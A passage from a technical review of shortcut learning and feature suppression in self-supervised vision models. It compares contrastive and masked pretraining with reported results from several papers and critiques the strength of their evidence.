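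The order of training matters as well as the final difficulty. Gang Li and colleagues' schedule reached 67.9% accuracy when run from easy to hard, but 63.3% when they reversed it and began by hiding whole parts. Reversing the schedule of hard patches mining also gave worse results than random masks. Early in training, a high reconstruction error may reflect little more than rich texture, so an adversary that follows the loss closely at that stage cannot reliably find the object.

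## When low-level features are useful, and training that keeps both kinds

Most remedies for shortcuts make some feature harder to use, usually a low-level one such as colour or texture. But low-level features can be useful too. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) noted that the first layer of many image networks learns edge filters and blobs of colour, which seem to suit many datasets and tasks. A remedy that removes such features could therefore do more harm than the shortcut.

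### What carries over to object detection

In *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) pretrained networks with momentum contrast on several image datasets, then fine-tuned every layer to detect objects in PASCAL VOC.

| Pretraining images | Number | ImageNet linear probe (%) | VOC detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,000 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
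| A tenth of ImageNet | 128,000 | 58.9 | 45.5 |
| Scenes (Places) | 2,449,000 | 57.1 | 46.7 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 163,000 | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| Synthetic streets (Synthia) | 365,000 | 13.5 | 37.4 |

The face photographs have almost nothing in common with the VOC objects except people. Yet pretraining on faces lowered the detection score by only 3.2 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 27. Most of that 3.2-point drop may come from using fewer images, since pretraining on a tenth of ImageNet did only 0.2 points better than pretraining on faces. Synthetic street images, whose low-level statistics differ from those of photographs, did much worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detection benefits mainly from low- and mid-level features.

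The evidence for this is indirect. Street scenes are also less varied than ImageNet, and fine-tuning lets the detector learn object categories from VOC's own labels. But the results show that an encoder with a poor ImageNet probe score can still be a good starting point for detection.

A colour shortcut can reduce the quality of the features that detection needs. When Zhao and colleagues used only flips and random crops, which allow matching by colour, the detection score was 43.2. Adding colour distortion and random conversion to greyscale raised it to 47.7. The same additions raised the score of a network pretrained on labels by only 0.9 points, from 45.5 to 46.4.

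Blocking the shortcut can also remove useful information. When Zhao and colleagues reconstructed images from the networks' features, the contrastive encoders preserved whole objects at the right place and scale but struggled to reproduce hue. Networks pretrained on labels lost large regions of the image, probably because a few distinctive parts are enough to identify a class. To keep more detail, the researchers used labels only to exclude images of the anchor's class from the negatives, and did not pull images of the same class together. This raised ImageNet probe accuracy from 67.5% to 68.9% and the detection score from 48.5 to 48.8, while ordinary supervised pretraining scored 46.2 on detection.

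### Global shape and local texture

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared what the same ViT-Base encoder learns from contrastive and masked training. Their main examples were MoCo v3 (a version of momentum contrast for transformers) and SimMIM. In each attention layer, a map of weights determines how much information each patch receives from the others. In MoCo v3's later layers, attention spanned long distances and followed the outlines of objects, while in SimMIM's it focused mainly on nearby and similar patches.

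MoCo v3's maps were also almost identical for every patch. Park and colleagues measured this with the normalised mutual information between the patch $q$ that collects information and the patch $k$ that supplies it,

$$\frac{I(q;k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The value is 0 if all patches share one map and 1 if each patch attends only to itself. It was much lower for MoCo v3 than for SimMIM in the later layers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) reaches the same contrast mathematically: masked reconstruction learns diverse attention patterns, and contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

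A shared attention map moves all the patches of an image in the same direction in feature space, which helps to separate one image from another but not one patch from its neighbours. This fits Park and colleagues' results, in which contrastive encoders did better in linear probes and masked encoders did better in object detection. After fine-tuning, contrastive training was ahead for small networks and masked training for large ones. Park and colleagues attribute the result for large networks to wasted capacity in the contrastive ones, since extra attention heads and layers add little if they all produce similar maps.

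On images with altered textures, MoCo v3 depended more on shape than a supervised network did, while SimMIM depended more on texture. Fine-grained noise also reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. These results are consistent with the finding that squared error mainly rewards smooth colour, because a model can reconstruct smooth colours well and still classify images by their texture. Establishing that a preference for texture is a shortcut would require evidence that learning texture had stopped the encoder from learning shape.

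### Why linear probes and fine-tuning disagree

After fine-tuning, masked models can overtake contrastive models that beat them in a linear probe. One reason is that their most useful features come before the last layers. Park and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every layer and found that SimMIM was more accurate than MoCo v3 in the early layers but lost accuracy in the last ones, which act as a decoder until fine-tuning retrains them. This explains only part of the linear-probe gap, because SimMIM's best layer was still worse than MoCo v3's.

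Another reason is that an encoder's output can contain information that a linear classifier cannot extract. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* separates the two properties formally. An output is sufficient if, once it is known, the view itself reveals nothing more about which image it came from. For a target feature $h$ with mean zero, linear readability depends instead on the error

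$$e(f) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(x) - a^\top (f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x))\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose an encoder outputs two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. The output determines the target exactly, but the best linear prediction is always zero, so the error equals the target's variance. This would count as feature suppression under the paper's definition, but not under Robinson and colleagues' stricter one.

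Fine-tuning accuracy may also reflect something other than learned content. In *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, Kong and Zhang pretrained MAE on a single photograph for five epochs, with strong augmentation, and then fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet for 100 epochs. It reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for a network trained from scratch for 100 epochs and 82.1% for one trained from scratch for 300. One photograph cannot teach an encoder much about a thousand classes, and Kong and Zhang suggest that masked pretraining gives a transformer a good starting point almost regardless of the data.

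They also pretrained on 1,000 photographs, one per class. The table adds their results without pretraining and with MAE on the full dataset:

| Pretraining | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned on 10% of labels (%) | Fine-tuned on all labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 34.9 | 80.9 |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 images | 37.3 | 45.8 | 79.2 |
| MAE, 1,000 images | 13.8 | 57.6 | 82.2 |
| MAE, all of ImageNet | 54.5 | 67.5 | 83.1 |

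When pretrained on 1,000 images, MoCo v3 was far ahead in the linear probe, but after fine-tuning on all labels it did worse than a network without pretraining. For MAE, pretraining on those images gave 59% of the gain from pretraining on the full dataset when the model was fine-tuned on all labels, 70% when it was fine-tuned on a tenth of them, and only 16% in the linear probe. MAE's linear probe results therefore depended much more on what it had learned from the rest of the data than its fine-tuning results did.

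This weakens both sides of the argument about shortcuts in masked models. A feature can be present even when the probe score is low, and a high score after fine-tuning may reflect something the model learned during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A better test would train a non-linear classifier on frozen features to recognise one specific feature, then compare its score with that of the same classifier on an untrained network.

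### Masking as invariance to occlusion

Contrastive learning makes an encoder insensitive to changes such as cropping and colour distortion. Kong and Zhang argue that masked modelling does the same for occlusion, the hiding of parts of an image. Let $x_v$ be the visible patches and $x_h$ the hidden ones, with encoder $f$ and decoder $d$. MAE minimises $\lVert d(f(x_v)) - x_h \rVert^2$. Now suppose that a second decoder $d'$ could recover the hidden patches if the encoder processed them directly, so that $x_h \approx d'(f(x_h))$. Substituting this gives

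$$\mathcal{L} \approx \lVert d(f(x_v)) - d'(f(x_h)) \rVert^2$$

The loss now compares two views of one image, as a contrastive method does for a positive pair. Complementary masks create the two views, and the similarity measure includes the decoders.

Kong and Zhang found that MAE's features for a masked image stayed similar to those for the complete image, while those of MoCo v3 and a supervised network changed much more when most of the image was hidden. These measurements are better evidence that the encoder becomes insensitive to occlusion than the algebra alone, because the decoders may differ and so could turn two very different encodings into the same pixels.

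They also replaced pixel reconstruction with InfoNCE on masked views. After 100 epochs of pretraining, fine-tuned accuracy was 82.9%, against 83.1% for MAE. Linear probe accuracy fell from 54.5% to 41.1%, but removing the placeholders for hidden patches from the encoder's input raised it to 56.2%. So the form of the loss may matter less than the masking.

A model that is insensitive to occlusion can still use a colour shortcut, however, because hiding patches changes an image's average colour very little. Kong and Zhang had trouble getting the InfoNCE version to converge until they added colour distortion, and they suspect that the model had been matching the two masked views by colour. Colour distortion did not help MAE. Matching colours can bring the InfoNCE loss close to its minimum, but reconstructing an image also requires putting each colour in the right place.

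### Combining reconstruction with matching

That difference is a reason to combine the two losses. Li, Fan and colleagues' 2020 experiment with digits on photographs is the clearest example, although the combination worked well only when training began with reconstruction alone.

Park and colleagues tested a simple weighted sum on ImageNet photographs, without planted features:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

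They used SimMIM's loss for the first term and MoCo v3's for the second. The combination beat either method alone, both in linear probes and after fine-tuning. At $\lambda = 0.2$, attention in the early layers differed from patch to patch, as in SimMIM, while in the later layers the patches shared a global attention map, as in MoCo v3. They did not test whether either loss alone had suppressed a particular feature, so the gain may come from complementary strengths rather than from avoiding a shortcut.

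Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, combine matching and reconstruction in a more elaborate way, called HyGDL. It first gives an image the colours and textures of another picture while keeping its layout. A student network processes the restyled image, a slowly averaged teacher processes the original, and a loss pulls their vectors together. The normalised average of the two vectors, $v$, defines the direction of the image's content. Any vector $z$ for that image then splits into two parts:

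$$c = (z^\top v)\,v, \qquad s = z - c$$

Here $c$ is the content and $s$ is the style. A decoder receives the encoded visible patches and a style vector, and reconstructs either the original image or the restyled one, depending on the style. Texture therefore remains available for reconstruction, but the method is designed to keep it out of the content.

These aims conflict because the style part shrinks as the student's and teacher's vectors become more similar. If both vectors have length 1, the style part has length 0.32 at a cosine similarity of 0.8 and 0.10 at a similarity of 0.98. If the vectors match perfectly, there is no style left for the decoder to use. Fu and colleagues used two content directions instead of one in their main experiments, which raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1%.

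They measured this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, by training on three types of image and testing on the fourth. MAE with the same style transfer scored 52.7%, and a version of SimCLR scored 50.1%. They call matching the most critical part of the method, but accuracy fell further when reconstruction was removed (to 37.7%) than when matching was removed (to 51.8%).

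On part of the larger DomainNet collection, HyGDL scored 29.3% against SimCLR's 23.1% when trained on photographs, paintings and sketches and tested on simpler drawings. When the training and test sets were swapped, HyGDL scored 26.1% against SimCLR's 28.6%. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the sparse line drawings in the training data, which give a masked model little to reconstruct. They did not test HyGDL on the full ImageNet, so its value for large-scale pretraining is unknown.

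Their evidence that MAE gradually replaces robust features with shortcuts is also weak. When MAE was pretrained on ImageNet-100, its probe accuracy on restyled images peaked at 13.2% after 1,000 epochs and fell to 12.6% after 1,600. A drop this small in one run could be chance.

### Keeping features in separate encoders

Multistage contrastive learning, the cluster-based method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the conflict by giving each stage its own encoder and joining their vectors. Starting each stage from scratch was important. On Trifeature at a temperature of 0.5, the first encoder recognised shape with 44% accuracy, and three stages trained from scratch raised this to 75%. When each stage instead continued from the previous encoder's weights, accuracy ended at 42%, even though the negatives had changed. This supports the view that an encoder can get stuck after learning an easy feature,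 at least within 200 epochs per stage.

The gain also depends on how badly the starting method suppresses features. The large gain on photographs combined with MNIST digits started from a SimCLR encoder that classified the photographs at chance level, whereas an ordinary momentum-contrast encoder already classified 77% of them correctly. On ImageNet, with no deliberately added shortcut, three stages raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 45.6% to 48.2%. Joining three encoders triples the computation needed to run the model. An ensemble of three ordinary encoders might also have gained a few points, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that control.

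For CLIP, joining the features of the original encoder and three fine-tuned ones raised average accuracy on the MMVP benchmark from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on the orientation and direction of objects fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Keeping the original features is therefore not enough if the others outweigh them when the model compares an image with a caption. Averaging the four encoders' weights instead gave an average accuracy of 29.6% and needs no more compute at inference than a single encoder.

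### Zero-flow encoders and watermarks

Wang and colleagues change the condition that the encoder has to meet. InfoNCE requires only enough information to pick the positive from the negatives. A zero-flow encoder should retain everything that one view of an image reveals about another, so that the second view $Z_2$ has nothing to add once its encoding is known:

$$Z_1 \perp Z_2 \mid f(Z_2)$$

The test for this comes from rectified flow, a method for generating images. It takes independent samples $X$ and $X'$ from two distributions and averages $X' - X$ over all pairs with the same midpoint. If the distributions are identical, this average is zero, because swapping the samples keeps the midpoint and reverses the difference. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, under a technical condition. They apply the test to two predictions of the first view, one based on the complete second view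 and the other only on its encoding. The loss penalises any nonzero average difference. An encoding that contains only a watermark would fail, since it predicts only the corner of the first view.

To test this on CIFAR-10, they gave each image its own random patch of 10 × 10 pixels in the top-left corner, about a tenth of the image. SimCLR's loss quickly fell to almost zero, while the zero-flow loss followed nearly the same course as without the patch. These are only loss curves, and a steady loss does not show what an encoder has learned. The linear probes on two other datasets, with a patch covering a ninth of each image, are more informative:

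| Method | STL10, clean (%) | STL10, watermarked (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, watermarked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| MAE | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

The watermark reduced SimCLR to random guessing on both datasets and did not harm the zero-flow encoder. But MAE was just as robust and more accurate, so this test gives no reason to prefer the new method to ordinary masked reconstruction. SimCLR was much more accurate than both on clean images. The zero-flow encoder and SimCLR used only three convolutional layers, which explains the very low scores on ImageNet. All the evidence for robustness comes from tests with planted shortcuts, and nobody has yet tested the method with a large encoder.

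### Fisher contrastive learning

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* treats every image as its own class, with its two views as the members. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the vectors of the two views differ, and $\Sigma_B$ how much the average vectors of different images differ. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{tr}\left((\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\right)$$

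where $\lambda$ is a small constant. If the outputs are uncorrelated and output $i$ has variance $w_i$ within images and $b_i$ between them, the trace is the sum of $b_i/(w_i+\lambda)$. Every additional output that agrees between views and differs between images raises this sum, so one good feature does not use up the available gain as it can with InfoNCE.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that the best encoder makes a selected set of features linearly readable. The theorem assumes that the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which the loss does not enforce. Without that condition, a watermark that matches exactly between views contributes $b/\lambda$, and the encoder can increase this without limit by scaling up its output.

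Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only as many features as the encoder has outputs, starting with those that agree best between views. A random 10-bit code has 1,024 values, from which a flexible encoder can compute 1,023 uncorrelated outputs that match perfectly between views. An encoder with fewer than 1,023 outputs could therefore reach the highest possible score from the code alone, so the theorem doesn't rule out the failure that random bits caused in SimCLR.

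The experiments are small. One uses simulated points with two informative coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. In a single run, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on the Fisher features and 58.0% on SimCLR's. However, the sign of the first input coordinate alone would classify about 91% of these points correctly, so both encoders had made the classes harder to tell apart.

In the medical test, the researchers pretrained encoders on about 10,000 images of white blood cells, then fine-tuned them to distinguish acute promyelocytic leukaemia from other types of acute myeloid leukaemia. Of 24 new patients, the Fisher encoder classified 18 correctly, VICReg 17 and SimCLR 16. A difference of one or two patients is too small to establish an advantage. Because the encoders were fine-tuned, even a larger difference would not show which features pretraining had preserved.
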